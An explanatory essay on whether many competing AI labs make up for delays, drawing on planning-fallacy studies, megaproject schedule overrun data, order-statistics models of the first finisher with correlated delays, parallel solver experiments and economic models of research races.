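# Do many competing AI labs make up for the delays of each one?

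## Why projects run late, and why one success among many might be on time

Several companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, are trying to build AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people. Large projects of nearly every kind finish later than planned, so some forecasters push back their estimates of when the first such system will exist. Others reply that many well-funded labs are working towards the same goal and only one has to succeed, so the first success could come on schedule even if most labs run late.

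How much delay competition can offset depends on how long the delays usually are and whether they affect the labs separately or together. Slippage is how much later a project finishes than planned. The slippage factor is the actual duration divided by the planned one, so a project planned for two years that takes three has a factor of 1.5. The first finisher is the lab or team that reaches the goal first, and the typical lab is the one with the median finishing date.

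### The planning fallacy

The best-known account of why people plan too little time for projects comes from *Intuitive Prediction* (Kahneman and Tversky, 1977), a report for the US Department of Defense that became a journal article in 1979. The two psychologists observed that scientists and writers underestimate how long a project will take even when they have overrun many times before, and called this the planning fallacy.

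They traced it to the information that planners use. A planner can think through the steps of the job at hand (the "internal approach") or ask how long similar jobs took (the "external approach"). Planners mostly use the internal approach, which produces short estimates because a job can be delayed in many ways. A building opens on time only if the materials arrive, the workers don't strike and the weather holds. Each disturbance is unlikely, but the chance of at least one may be large. For example, if there are ten independent disturbances, each with a 10% chance of happening, the building has a 35% chance of avoiding them all.

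Kahneman and Tversky doubted that planners could fix an estimate by adding a margin, because people who do so stay too close to their original figure. It is better to start from the completion times of similar projects. But some predictions have hardly any similar cases to draw on, and Kahneman and Tversky gave the date of an effective cure for leukaemia as an example. Predicting when AI will reach a new level looks more like predicting that date than predicting when a stretch of road will be finished. Their partial remedy was to express overruns as percentages, which makes projects in very different technologies easier to compare. The slippage factor allows the same kind of comparison for time.

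Buehler, Griffin and Ross (1994), in *Exploring the "Planning Fallacy"*, tested the idea by telephoning 37 psychology students at the University of Waterloo in Canada who were in the last semester of an honours thesis. Each student gave a best estimate of the submission date, a date assuming everything went perfectly, and a date assuming everything went wrong. The course coordinator recorded when each thesis came in.

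The students' best estimates averaged 33.9 days, but they took an average of 55.5, about 1.6 times as long. Only 29.7% finished by their best estimate, and only 48.7% by their worst-case date. The averages cover the 33 students who submitted. Four more had still not finished two semesters after the survey, so the average delay for the whole group was longer.

Many students finished within five or ten days of their best estimate, some finished very late, and almost nobody finished well ahead of it. A group like this will probably include someone who finishes close to schedule, but even in a larger group, the first to finish will not be far ahead of schedule. Although the forecasts were biased toward early dates, students who predicted a later date tended to finish later, with a correlation of 0.77 between predicted and actual times.

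In a second study, Buehler and colleagues asked students about tasks they intended to finish within a week. Academic tasks took 10.7 days on average against a forecast of 5.8, and other tasks, such as fixing a bicycle, took 9.2 against 5.0. The students had felt 74% sure of their academic forecasts and met 37% of them. Knowing that the researchers would check made no difference. In a third study, students stated their deadline for an assignment before forecasting when they would finish it. Those who finished took 7.1 days against a forecast of 6.0, a much smaller gap. The slippage factor ranged from about 1.2 to more than 1.8 across quite similar groups, so no single value should be treated as a constant.

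In the third study, the researchers also recorded the students thinking aloud as they made their forecasts. About 71% of their thoughts were about plans for the task, and 7% were about relevant past experience. When the researchers told participants in a fourth study to connect their past experience with the forecast, the optimism disappeared. *Backward planning* reviews later work that documented the bias in a wide range of personal, academic and work-related tasks.

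In the fifth study, observers who predicted when somebody else would finish overestimated the time instead of underestimating it. The planning fallacy is an error people make about their own plans, so an outsider who extrapolates a trend in AI capabilities has not necessarily made it. Applying a standard slippage factor to the outsider's forecast may therefore correct for optimism that was never there. The case for a correction is stronger when the forecast starts from a date that a lab set for itself.

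### The record of large projects

Students' theses differ greatly from research programmes that cost billions. Bent Flyvbjerg, a Danish economic geographer, has the largest collection of figures on big projects. It covers more than 16,000 projects in over 20 fields and 136 countries, going back to 1910, according to strategy+business' *Why do large projects go over budget?*, a review of the book *How Big Things Get Done* (2023) by Flyvbjerg and Gardner. They report that nearly 48% of projects finish on budget, 8.5% finish on budget and on time, and 0.5% also deliver the benefits their planners expected.

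The 8.5% excludes projects that finished on time but over budget, so the share that finished on time must be at least 8.5% and could be a good deal higher. Flyvbjerg and Budzier (2019) give figures for schedule alone in *Report for the Commission of Inquiry Respecting the Muskrat Falls Project*, which they wrote for a Canadian inquiry into a hydroelectric dam. They measured each project from the decision to build until the start of operations.

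| Type of project | Projects in sample | Average schedule overrun | Share that ran late |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear power | 191 | 65% | 93% |
| Rail | 308 | 48% | 80% |
| Hydroelectric dams | 274 | 42% | 80% |
| Thermal power | 124 | 36% | 76% |
| Wind power | 53 | 22% | 64% |
| Roads | 963 | 20% | 71% |
| Solar power | 39 | 0% | 22% |

The differences between project types are at least as informative as the general lateness. Flyvbjerg and Budzier conclude that fast, modular projects do best and slow, bespoke ones do worst. An AI lab's place in the table is debatable. Training a larger model repeats a familiar procedure on standard hardware, which is a little like adding solar panels. The search for an undiscovered method has no fixed scope, and even the nuclear figures may be too optimistic for it.

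Some projects also run far later than the average. Half of the dams ran more than 27% over schedule, but the average was 42% because a few ran very late. The results ranged from 29% early to 402% late. *Quantitative Cost and Schedule Risk Analysis of Nuclear Waste Storage* (2019) found that one in five nuclear projects took more than twice as long as planned. A race with many entrants offers good protection against such long delays, because the slowest teams don't affect when the first one finishes. It offers much less hope of an early finish, since even the earliest dam in the sample saved less than a third of its planned time.

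Flyvbjerg and Budzier blame dam delays on optimism and on deliberate understatement by planners competing for approval and money. Project managers usually explain delays by bad luck, such as difficult ground or a late permit. They argue that if luck were the cause, early finishes would be about as common as late ones, and schedules would have become more accurate with experience, but dam overruns have stayed constant for 60 years.

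AI labs compete for money and staff too, so they may have similar reasons to announce early dates. Brunnermeier and colleagues (2008), in *The Planning Fallacy*, compared an economic model of planning with existing psychological experiments and reported that planning errors increase with rewards for speed and decrease with rewards for accurate prediction. If the finding carries over to labs, whose race rewards speed, an extra competitor adds another chance that some lab finishes on time but also makes every lab's plan a little less realistic.

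### One success among many

The argument from competition is short in its simplest form. Suppose that each team has a chance p of meeting its plan, and so a chance 1 − p of missing it. If the teams are independent, the chance that all N of them miss is 1 − p multiplied by itself N times. In every other case at least one team succeeds:

chance of at least one success = 1 − (1 − p)^N

If five teams each have an 8.5% chance of finishing on time, the chance that all five are late is 0.915^5, or 0.64, so the chance that at least one is on time is about 36%. If each team's chance is 30%, close to the share of students in the thesis study and of roads in the table that finished on time, the chance that all five are late is 0.17, and the chance that at least one is on time is about 83%.

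Kahneman and Tversky's arithmetic for the building also works in reverse. A single project is likely to run late because many things must all go right, but when there are several projects, only one of them has to go right.

The result depends heavily on p. If p is 30%, two teams are enough for a slightly better than even chance that at least one finishes on time; if p is 8.5%, it takes eight. With the shares from the table, the chance that at least one of five independent projects finishes on time would be 30% for nuclear projects, 67% for dams and 82% for roads. Anyone who relies on the number of labs therefore also needs to judge how realistic each lab's plan is.

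Whether a missed date reflects a fallacy depends in part on what the plan is for. Planners of large projects often choose targets by percentile. A project has a 50% chance of meeting a P50 date and an 80% chance of meeting a P80 date. Flyvbjerg and Budzier describe arrangements in which contractors get a P30 target to keep them under pressure, while the funder holds a reserve up to P80. A lab that announces a P30 date and misses it has not committed a fallacy, because the date had only a 30% chance of being met.

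The percentile can itself be wrong, as it was for the Niagara Tunnel in Canada. Its owner, Ontario Power Generation, allowed the tunnelling contract 36 weeks of extra time, which was supposed to give a 90% chance of meeting the targets. The boring machine advanced about 6 metres a day instead of 14.5, and the project finished 42 months late.

The formula also assumes that all the teams have the same p and aim at the same goal by the same date. Unequal chances are easy to handle by multiplying together each team's own chance of missing. Independence is a much larger assumption, and it is the one to test against earlier races, the labs' own record and the facts about their chips, methods and data.

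### Private and shared delays

Delays at two teams are correlated if learning that one team is late should raise our estimate of the chance that the other is late too, and independent if it should leave that estimate unchanged.

A private delay affects only one lab. For example, a lead researcher may resign, or a training run (the long computation that produces a model) may fail, so that the lab has to start again. A shared delay has a common cause and affects all or most labs at once. The manufacturer that supplies them all with chips may fall behind, or a method they all rely on may stop producing improvements.

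Correlation measures how closely the labs' delays move together, from 0 (independent) to 1 (identical). The formula assumes a correlation of 0. At 1, the labs are either all on time or all late, so five labs are no more likely than one to produce an on-time success, and the 36% and 83% fall to 8.5% and 30%. Intermediate correlations give chances between these values.

A poor record does not by itself show that delays are correlated. Because 93% of nuclear projects ran late, p is low for each one, but the formula already accounts for a low p. The 93% figure doesn't show whether the few punctual projects were scattered at random or clustered in favourable years. The question for AI is whether other labs also run later than usual when one lab does.

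Forecasters can also exclude shared delays by assumption, and readers may not notice. AI 2027's *Timelines Forecast*, which accompanies a scenario of very rapid AI progress, excludes large-scale catastrophes, slowdowns that governments or labs impose, and significant supply chain disruptions. Most of these would delay many labs at once, and a forecast of what will actually happen has to account for them.

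### Early compared with what?

The claim that competition makes up for delay can refer to any of three comparisons, each of which can give a different answer. Here are five invented labs that start on the same day, with project durations in months.

| Lab | Planned | Actual | Slippage factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 18 | 33 | 1.83 |
| B | 20 | 38 | 1.90 |
| C | 24 | 36 | 1.50 |
| D | 24 | 24 | 1.00 |
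| E | 30 | 45 | 1.50 |

Lab D finishes first, at 24 months, a year ahead of Lab C, which is the typical lab because its finishing time of 36 months is the middle one. Some lead is nearly automatic, because the lowest of several numbers cannot be higher than the middle one. The lead measures how far apart the labs' finishing times are and is not evidence that any lab kept to its schedule.

The first lab to finish is exactly on time by the typical lab's plan, which is Lab C's 24 months. People usually mean this when they say that competition offsets delay. The at-least-one formula applies directly to this comparison if the labs all planned to finish on the same date.

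Lab A announced the earliest date of any lab, 18 months. Measured against that date, the first finisher is six months late, even though one lab kept exactly to its plan. This is the hardest of the tests, and adding labs does not reliably make it easier, because a larger group is more likely to include both an exceptionally fast team and an exceptionally optimistic planner.

Kahneman and Tversky recommended moving an extreme forecast towards the average of its class, and moving it further the less reliable such forecasts have been. How far to move the most ambitious lab's date therefore depends on how reliable labs' forecasts have been. The students' thesis forecasts had a correlation of 0.77 with actual completion times, so an extreme one would need only a modest shift towards the student average, in addition to the correction for general optimism. For the academic tasks in the second study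 the correlation was only 0.36, so an unusually early date deserved much less trust.

How a forecaster should correct for delays depends on which dates are being compared. Multiplying the typical lab's plan of 24 months by a slippage factor of 1.5 gives 36 months, which is right for the typical lab in the table but a year too late for the first lab to finish. Using the earliest announced date without any correction gives a date six months too early for that first lab.

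### What counts as a milestone

Each of these comparisons needs a milestone, meaning a stated level of capability that a particular lab can reach on a particular date. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) begins its discussion of timelines by choosing such a level for artificial general intelligence (AGI). It uses "Exceptional AGI", which Morris and colleagues defined in 2023, and calls timelines short if a system of that level arrives before the end of the decade.

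Other forecasters use different thresholds for other purposes. Forethought's *Broad Timelines* sets its threshold at the point when AI could take over from humanity if its aims were wrong, has made half of all people permanently unemployable, or has doubled the global rate of technological progress. That is sensible for somebody planning a career or a strategy around the arrival of such AI, but it is awkward as the finish line of a race between labs. Several labs' products might together double the rate of progress over years, so no single lab would have finished first.

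AI 2027 uses a milestone specific to one company, the point when the leading AGI developer has built a "superhuman coder" for internal use. This is hard to observe, because outsiders may learn the date long afterwards or never, and a rival could have built one earlier without telling anyone.

A vague goal also tends to make the first claimed success come too early. If each lab defines the goal for itself, the earliest claim will often come from the lab with the loosest definition, and more labs means more definitions. A lab can also make a late project count as on time by lowering its standard for success. This raises the measured p, and with it the chance of at least one success on time, even though no system has become more capable.

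## The mathematics of the first finisher

Competition can bring the first success forward only if labs finish at different times. The gain grows with the number of labs and with how much their finishing times vary, and it shrinks as more of that variation comes from shared causes.

Most of this section uses one example, in which five labs each plan to reach the same milestone in 24 months. The typical slippage factor is 1.5, so each lab has an even chance of finishing within 36 months. Each has about a two-thirds chance of finishing between 24 and 54 months. These inputs are illustrative. A factor of 1.5 is close to the average for the rail projects in Flyvbjerg and Budzier's table, and the spread of finishing times is an assumption.

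### The earliest of several durations

Let F(t) be the chance that one lab finishes within t months. If N labs are independent and have the same F, the at-least-one formula from the previous section holds for any date t:

chance that the first of N labs finishes within t months = 1 − (1 − F(t))^N

Applied to every date in turn, it gives the full distribution of the first finisher's time.

| Months since the start | Chance that one given lab has finished | Chance that the first of five independent labs has finished |
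|---|---|---|
| 18 | 4% | 19% |
| 24 | 16% | 57% |
| 30 | 32% | 86% |
| 36 | 50% | 97% |
| 48 | 76% | 99.9% |

The first of five labs has an even chance of finishing by about month 23. For any distribution, setting the formula equal to one half and solving for F(t) gives the chance that a single lab has finished by the first finisher's median date. That chance is 21% with three labs, 13% with five, and 7% with ten. A forecaster therefore needs to know how often a lab finishes unusually early, and the average delay is a poor guide to that.

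Very long overruns have little effect on when the first lab finishes. If every outcome later than 36 months took twice as long as in the example, the mean duration for one lab would rise from 39 months to 65. The first finisher's date would change only if all five labs missed month 36, which has a 1 in 32 chance, so the mean time to the first finish would rise by little more than a month.

Computer scientists use the same formula when they run many copies of a program and stop as soon as one succeeds. In *Prediction of Parallel Speed-ups for Las Vegas Algorithms* (2012), Truchet, Richoux and Codognet studied programs that search partly at random, so their running time varies between runs. They ran one such program between 638 and 720 times on each of three puzzles, fitted a curve to the results and predicted how quickly the first of many copies would finish.

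One puzzle was to fill a 200 × 200 magic square, a grid in which every row and column has the same sum. The median run took about two minutes and the slowest more than two hours. Truchet and colleagues predicted from their curve that the first of 64 copies to finish would need 28.3 times fewer steps than an average single run, and they measured 29.9. Their predictions for the other two puzzles were less accurate with many copies, but the error was within about 30% of the measured speed-up in most cases and 43% in the worst.

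*Constraint Satisfaction Programming for the No-three-in-line Problem* (Prellberg, 2026) gives a more recent example of how much the fastest runs matter. Prellberg looked for ways to place 2n points on an n × n grid with no three in a straight line. He started 384 copies of a solver and stopped them all when one found a solution. To work out how long this would take for a given grid, he timed single runs up to a cutoff by which the first of 384 had about a 99% chance of finishing. By the formula, a single run has only a 1.2% chance of finishing by then, so how long the other 98.8% would have taken made almost no difference.

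Unlike copies of a solver, some labs start well behind others. Suppose one lab plans to finish in 24 months and the other four plan on 36, with the same slippage factors as before. Each of the four has about a 2% chance of finishing within 24 months. The chance that at least one of the five finishes by then is 23%, compared with 57% when all five plan on 24 months. Just two labs with 24-month plans would have a 29% chance. Counting labs that are well behind the leader therefore overstates the effect of competition.

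### Correlated delays

The copies of a solver are independent because each starts from its own random number. Labs buy similar chips and use similar methods, so a realistic calculation has to allow for delays that they share. A simple way to do this is to split each lab's slippage into a shared part and a private part:

log slippage factor of lab i = m + s(√ρ·Z + √(1 − ρ)·e_i)

Logarithms are convenient because they turn multiplication into addition. The constant m is the logarithm of the typical factor, so a typical factor of 1.5 gives m = 0.405. The constant s measures how widely the factors vary, and s = 0.4 gives the range of 24 to 54 months in the example. Z and the e_i are independent draws from the standard normal distribution, the bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. All labs have the same Z and each has its own e_i, so the correlation between any two labs' log factors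 is ρ.

The square roots keep the total spread at s for every value of ρ. Raising ρ therefore makes the labs more likely to be late together without changing any one lab's prospects.

Z moves every lab by the same amount, so it can't change the order in which they finish. The first finisher is the lab with the lowest e_i. Let −c_N be the average value of the lowest of N standard normal draws. Since Z averages zero, the result is:

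mean log slippage factor of the first finisher = m − c_N·s·√(1 − ρ)

*Moments of Order Statistics from the Equicorrelated Multivariate Normal Distribution* (Owen and Steck, 1962) shows how to calculate the averages of ranked normal values at any common correlation from the averages for independent values.

The constant c_N comes from standard tables. Cook (2022), in *Order statistics for normal distributions*, gives the integral that defines it and notes that the average gap between the highest and lowest of N draws is twice c_N. Quality-control engineers use this average gap to set limits on factory measurements, and the University of York's *Factors useful in the Construction of Control Charts* lists it as 1.693 for three draws, 2.326 for five and 3.078 for ten. Halving these gives c_N = 0.85, 1.16 and 1.54.

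The constant grows slowly. It is 1.87 for 20 draws and 2.15 for 39, according to a University of Washington table, so going from 10 labs to 20 adds less than going from 5 to 10.

With the inputs of the example, the formula gives these durations for the first finisher, in months:

| Correlation ρ | One lab | First of 3 | First of 5 | First of 10 | First of 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 36 | 26 | 23 | 19 | 17 |
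| 0.5 | 36 | 28 | 26 | 23 | 21 |
| 0.8 | 36 | 31 | 29 | 27 | 26 |
| 1 | 36 | 36 | 36 | 36 | 36 |

Multiplying the exponential of the mean log factor by 24 converts the formula's result to months. This gives a typical value, close to the median and slightly below the arithmetic mean.

One lab working alone is 12 months late. Five independent labs remove the whole delay and a little more. With a correlation of 0.5 between them, five labs remove about 10 of the 12 months, and with 0.8 they remove about 7, so even strongly correlated labs offset a good part of the delay. The chance that at least one of the five finishes within 24 months falls faster as the correlation rises, from 57% for independent labs to about 41% at 0.5 and 30% at 0.8, compared with 16% for a single lab.

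Competition offsets the typical slippage in full when c_N·s·√(1 − ρ) is at least as large as m. Solving for the correlation gives:

ρ ≤ 1 − (m / (c_N·s))²

Three labs can't make up for the delay even if they are independent, because 0.85 × 0.4 is only 0.34, which is less than the required 0.405. Four independent labs barely make up for it. Five labs can do so if the correlation between them is no higher than about 0.24, and for ten labs the limit is about 0.57.

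These limits are sensitive to the inputs. If s is 0.3 instead of 0.4, five labs can't offset a factor of 1.5 at any correlation from 0 to 1. If s is 0.6, they can do so up to a correlation of 0.66. With s at 0.4, lowering the typical factor to 1.2 raises the limit for five labs to 0.85, while even ten labs can't fully offset a factor of 2. Someone who knows the correlation but not the spread therefore can't tell whether competition makes up for the delays.

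Optimism shared by all labs is part of m and doesn't add to ρ. But in practice, forecasters don't know m. If the true typical factor could be 1.2 or 2, the labs could all finish earlier or later together. For the forecaster, this uncertainty works just like Z, and adding labs doesn't reduce it.

Correlation also makes the first finisher's date harder to predict. With five independent labs, there is about a two-thirds chance that the first one finishes between months 17 and 30. With a correlation of 0.8, the same range is roughly months 20 to 43, which is almost as wide in proportion as the range for one lab. Anyone who forecasts a narrow range because many labs are competing is implicitly assuming that the delays are mostly specific to each lab.

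The normal distribution is a convenience, and real delays may not follow it. For two labs, a limit on the first finisher's advantage holds without that assumption. *Maximizing the expected range from dependent observations under mean-variance information* (2014) gives an upper bound on the average of the larger of two correlated quantities, using only their means, spreads and correlation. Reversing the signs gives a lower bound on the average of the smaller. If both labs have the same mean and spread, the first finisher's mean log factor is at most 0.71·s·√(1 − ρ) below m, compared with 0.56·s·√(1 − ρ) under the normal model.

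In the example, two independent labs could thus bring the first date to about 27 months at best, whatever the shape of the distribution, and the normal model gives 29. The bound also shrinks with √(1 − ρ), so this effect of correlation does not depend on the normal model. But the bound applies only to two labs and does not limit how early the first of ten could finish.

Correlations can also be negative. If one lab hires away another's best researchers, it may speed up while the other slows down. A larger group limits how negative the correlations can be overall, since five labs can't all move in opposite directions from one another. Owen and Steck put the lowest possible correlation shared by every pair of N labs at −1/(N − 1), which is −0.25 for five labs. At that extreme, the first finisher in the example would take about 21 months instead of 23.

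### Work that extra labs cannot shorten

The normal model sets no lower limit on finishing times, so with enough independent labs it predicts that one will finish a 24-month project in a few weeks. But real projects contain steps that take a certain time however many teams attempt them. For example, if five labs each need a year to build and equip a data centre, all five have to wait a year.

A second model makes this limit explicit. Each lab goes through a phase of fixed length and then a private phase of unpredictable length. If the private phase follows an exponential distribution, a lab's chance of finishing next month is the same however long it has already been trying. This distribution suits a search for an idea that could come at any time.

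If the private phase lasts μ months on average, the chance that one lab is still searching after t months is e^(−t/μ). The chance that N independent labs are all still searching is e^(−Nt/μ), which is the same curve with the mean divided by N. Adding the fixed phase gives:

mean time of the first finisher = fixed phase + μ/N

With a fixed phase of 12 months and a private phase averaging 12 months, one lab takes 24 months on average. With two labs, the first finishes in an average of 18 months, and with three, 16. Five labs reduce the average to 14.4 months and ten to 13.2, but adding more labs can't reduce it below 12.

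Whether this offsets slippage depends on how the work divides between the fixed and private phases. If one lab's 24-month average reflects a slippage factor of 1.5, the plan was 16 months, and three labs are enough to meet it. If the fixed phase takes 18 of the 24 months and the private phase averages 6, the labs can't meet the plan, however many there are. If the fixed phase runs late for every lab, the first finisher is late by the full amount. For example, if that phase takes 18 months instead of 12, the first of five labs finishes in 20.4 months instead of 14.4.

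The fixed phase is easy to overlook because it need not make the labs' total durations correlated. In the example, the fixed phase is always 12 months and each lab's private phase is independent, so the correlation between total durations is zero. Someone who measured it could wrongly conclude that more labs would keep bringing the date forward at the same pace. A low ρ is therefore not enough to show that competition can offset a delay.

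Prellberg's solver runs fit this model well. In each run, the solver spends a fixed start-up period building and simplifying the problem, then searches for a length of time that depends on luck. For a grid of size 34, he estimated a start-up period of 2.9 seconds and an average of 4.4 seconds until the first of 384 runs succeeded, so start-up accounted for two thirds of the wait. For size 44, start-up took 33 seconds and the average wait was 410 seconds. Extra attempts shorten only the search, so they help most when the search takes up nearly all of the wait. Doubling the number of runs would cut the wait by about 17% for the smaller grid and 46% for the larger one.

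The three puzzles that Truchet and colleagues studied gained different amounts from running many copies, because their fastest runs differed in length relative to the average. In one puzzle, which involves placing marks on a grid under strict spacing rules, the fastest run was negligible compared with the average. The speed-up was roughly equal to the number of copies, and 256 copies needed 290 times fewer steps than one. In another, the goal is to find a sequence of notes in which no interval occurs twice. The fastest run took about 1% of the average time, so under the model the speed-up could not exceed about 91, however many copies ran. The measured speed-up with 256 copies was 48.

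They estimated the fixed period from the fastest run they had seen. This method is rough because more runs might have revealed a lower minimum, and in principle a lucky start could solve any of these puzzles immediately. A forecaster has the same problem with labs, and far fewer completed projects to look at.

A fast and predictable program gains less from competition than a slow and erratic one. *Using Sequential Runtime Distributions for the Parallel Speedup Prediction* (Arbelaez, Truchet and Codognet, 2013) compared two programs for solving logic problems, CCASAT and Sparrow, running each 500 times on one processor. On one problem, CCASAT took 382 seconds on average and 133 at its fastest, while Sparrow took 782 seconds on average and 162 at its fastest. The best of 500 attempts was about three times as fast as the average for CCASAT and almost five times as fast for Sparrow. In tests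 with up to 384 processors, Sparrow generally gained more from running many copies.

If AI development becomes more routine, the same could happen to the labs. They would probably keep closer to their plans, which would lower m, but s would fall too, so the first finisher would have a smaller lead over the typical lab.

### When labs copy each other

The calculation so far assumes that each lab does all the work itself. In practice, labs read one another's papers, hire one another's staff and study one another's products. If a lab can use a rival's advances, the first success may come earlier than any lab could have managed alone.

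Here are two invented labs whose projects have three stages, with durations in months:

| | Stage 1 | Stage 2 | Stage 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lab A | 4 | 10 | 4 | 18 |
| Lab B | 9 | 3 | 6 | 18 |
| Faster of the two | 4 | 3 | 4 | 11 |

Without copying, both labs finish after 18 months, so competition saves no time. Suppose instead that each lab can copy a completed stage immediately. Lab A finishes stage 1 after 4 months, and both labs begin stage 2. Lab B finishes stage 2 after 3 more months, and Lab A finishes stage 3 after another 4. The first success comes after 11 months.

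The sum of the fastest stage times is never longer than the fastest single lab's total. In each stage, the fastest time is at most as long as any lab's time, so the sum of the fastest times is at most as long as any lab's total, including the shortest. The two are equal only if one lab is fastest, or tied for fastest, in every stage, and copying helps most when labs have different strengths.

Delays in copying reduce the gain quickly. If it takes two months to copy a completed stage, Lab B can't start stage 2 until month 6 and finishes it in month 9. It could then complete stage 3 on its own by month 15. Lab A copies stage 2 by month 11 and also finishes in month 15. If copying takes five months, Lab B completes stage 1 itself by then, and the first success again takes 18 months. Copying also doesn't help with a stage that is slow for every lab, since there is no faster version to copy.

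Experiments with AI agents offer some evidence that sharing partial progress can work better than separate attempts. *Scaling Discovery through Test-Time Communication* (Park, Kontonis and colleagues, 2026) tested groups of identical agents on 25 puzzle games that come without instructions. Each game has several levels, and what an agent learns in one level helps with the next. In some trials the agents worked alone, and in others they shared findings through a common directory.

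Five communicating agents completed 8.0% of the games, and the best of five independent agents completed 2.2%. Park and colleagues calculated that it would take 33 independent agents to match the five that communicated, and 13 to match a group of three. The clearest case was a game that no agent completed in 64 solo trials but that groups of five completed 65% of the time. When each independent attempt has almost no chance of success, more attempts add very little, but agents can still succeed by combining their partial successes.

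The communicating agents' advantage came from a handful of the games. Independent agents did better than communicating ones when computing power was scarce, because coordination used some of it. On a set of command-line tasks with less reliable feedback, two communicating agents did no better than two independent ones. Park and colleagues concluded that agents need a clear measure of progress to tell which of their peers' results are worth adopting.

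Labs are worse placed than these agents. The agents had instructions to publish their findings with evidence, while companies have commercial reasons to keep theirs secret. The agents also had to choose different approaches and keep some variation after adopting a colleague's. Labs have no such rule, so those that copy the same successful method may all get stuck if it stops working. Copying therefore shortens the stages that one lab has already solved, but it can make delays in the remaining stages more correlated.

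Copying also makes the labs finish closer together. In the example with immediate copying, Lab B is only two months from the end of stage 3 when Lab A finishes, and it can copy the result straight away. Small gaps between rivals' releases could therefore come from either copying or shared delays, which complicates any attempt to estimate ρ from those gaps.

### Why the earliest announced date is too early

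News reports tend to pick the most ambitious date any lab has announced. That date is the earliest of several, so the mathematics of the first finisher applies to it too.

Suppose that labs are not optimistic. Five labs face equally long projects that will typically take 24 months, and each lab's estimate of the duration is as likely to be too high as too low. If the log estimates have a standard deviation of 0.2, about two thirds of the estimates lie between 20 and 29 months. The earliest of the five estimates will typically be 24 × e^(−1.16 × 0.2), or 19 months, and the earliest of 20 will be about 16.5. The lab with the earliest date has probably underestimated by an unusually large amount, even though the labs' estimates are right on average.

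Slippage adds to this. If the labs again typically take 36 months, their plans scatter around 24 months in the same way, and the differences between the plans do not predict how long each lab will really take, the earliest announced date is again 19 months. The first finisher takes about 23 months if the labs are independent, 26 at a correlation of 0.5 and 29 at 0.8, so it misses that date by 4, 7 or 10 months. The first of five independent labs would still meet the typical plan of 24 months.

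Adding labs makes up for delays only slowly, because it also brings more early announcements. If the labs' delays were independent, it would take 29 labs for the first finisher to match the earliest announcement. If the delays had a correlation of 0.5, it would take more than a million labs, and at 0.75 or above no number would be enough.

The gap is smaller if a lab whose plan is 10% shorter also tends to finish 10% sooner, as it might if it has a better method or more chips. The first of five labs then takes about 21 months when slippage is independent, 24 at a correlation of 0.5 and 26 at 0.8, while the shortest announced plan is still 19 months.

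## Economic models of research races

The formulas for the first finisher take each lab's chance of success as given. But labs consider their rivals when they decide how much to spend and which methods to try. An extra competitor might make the others hurry or discourage them, and it might draw them towards the method it uses or away from it. Economists have modelled such decisions since the 1950s, first for weapons development and later for patents.

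### Parallel projects with one sponsor

In the easiest case, a single sponsor pays several teams and can stop any of them. In *The Economics of Parallel R and D Efforts*, a RAND Corporation memorandum, Nelson (1959) studied when the US Air Force should do this. The sponsor starts several designs at once, waits for early results and then drops all but the most promising. Nelson thought this approach was most clearly justified when the technical advance is large, nobody knows which design is best, and prototypes cost little compared with the whole system.

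For example, if a prototype costs $5 million and completing the system costs another $80 million, taking four designs to the prototype stage and completing one costs $100 million, compared with $85 million for a single design. If the prototype costs $60 million and completing the system costs another $25 million, the four-design strategy costs $265 million, more than three times as much as a single design.

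The early results also have to be informative. According to *The Economics of Parallel R and D Efforts*, parallel work may be a very good strategy if the early stages can substantially reduce the uncertainty. In the previous section's example, one team typically takes 36 months, and the fastest of five independent teams typically takes 23. If the prototypes showed for certain which team would be fastest, the sponsor could pay only that team to finish and would typically have its system in 23 months. If they gave no indication of speed, the sponsor would be picking a team at random and would typically wait 36 months.

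Competing labs have no such sponsor. A lab that has fallen behind keeps its chips and staff as long as its investors will fund it, so resources do not automatically move to the leader when news emerges about who is ahead.

### How rivals change spending

In a patent race, firms compete for a prize that only the first to succeed will win. Loury (1979), in *Market Structure and Innovation*, modelled N identical firms that each spend an amount x and get a success rate h(x), the chance per unit of time of succeeding if they have not succeeded yet. Independent success rates add up, so:

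expected time to first success = 1/(N·h(x))

This is the previous section's model of an unpredictable search, without the fixed phase. But here each firm chooses x to maximise its expected profit, which in Loury's model is:

W·h(x)/(a + r + h(x)) − x

W is the value of the prize on the day of success, a is the combined success rate of all the rivals, r is the discount rate, and x is the amount the firm pays at the start and never gets back. More rivals raise a, which lowers a firm's chance of winning for any given x, so each firm spends less. The first success still comes sooner, because the extra firms more than make up for each firm's lower spending.

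Lee and Wilde (1980), in *Market Structure and Innovation*, changed the assumption about costs. Apart from a fixed entry cost F, their firms pay x per unit of time until somebody succeeds, and the expected profit becomes:

(W·h(x) − x)/(a + r + h(x)) − F

A firm now stops spending when a rival wins. Adding rivals therefore reduces a firm's expected costs in the same proportion as its expected prize, so it no longer discourages the firm. The risk of being beaten still gives the firm a reason to hurry, so each firm spends more as the number of rivals grows.

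The table assumes that quadrupling a firm's spending doubles its success rate and that the average wait with two firms is 24 months. It ignores discounting.

| Number of firms | Spending per firm stays the same | Firms pay at the start (Loury) | Firms pay until someone succeeds (Lee and Wilde) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 24 months | 24 months | 24 months |
| 5 | 9.6 months | 12 months | 7.2 months |
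| 10 | 4.8 months | 8 months | 3.4 months |

When the number of firms rises from two to five, each firm spends 36% less under Loury's assumption and 78% more per month under Lee and Wilde's.

AI labs have both kinds of cost. A data centre built years in advance is closer to Loury's lump sum, and salaries and rented chips are closer to Lee and Wilde's running cost. However, a lab that loses the race to a milestone will often keep spending, because it can still sell a similar product.

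Neither model includes a plan that a firm could miss, so neither predicts slippage. A lab that announces a date usually knows its rivals and has probably allowed for the pressure to hurry. A forecaster who expects the lab to finish early because of that pressure would be counting it twice. Competition helps a lab beat its plan only if it turns out stronger than the lab expected.

### Why rivals may choose similar approaches

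Dasgupta and Maskin (1987), in *The Simple Economics of Research Portfolios*, asked whether competing firms choose a good mix of projects. In their model, two firms each pick a project from a range. Projects that are closer together have more strongly correlated results, and unusual projects cost more. Society benefits only from the better of the two results, and the winner takes the whole prize.

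A firm that moves to a less common approach makes it more likely that its rival will succeed when the firm itself fails. This is good for society, which only needs one success, but the benefit goes to the rival, so the firm has no reason to take it into account. As a result, both firms choose projects that are more alike than is best for society.

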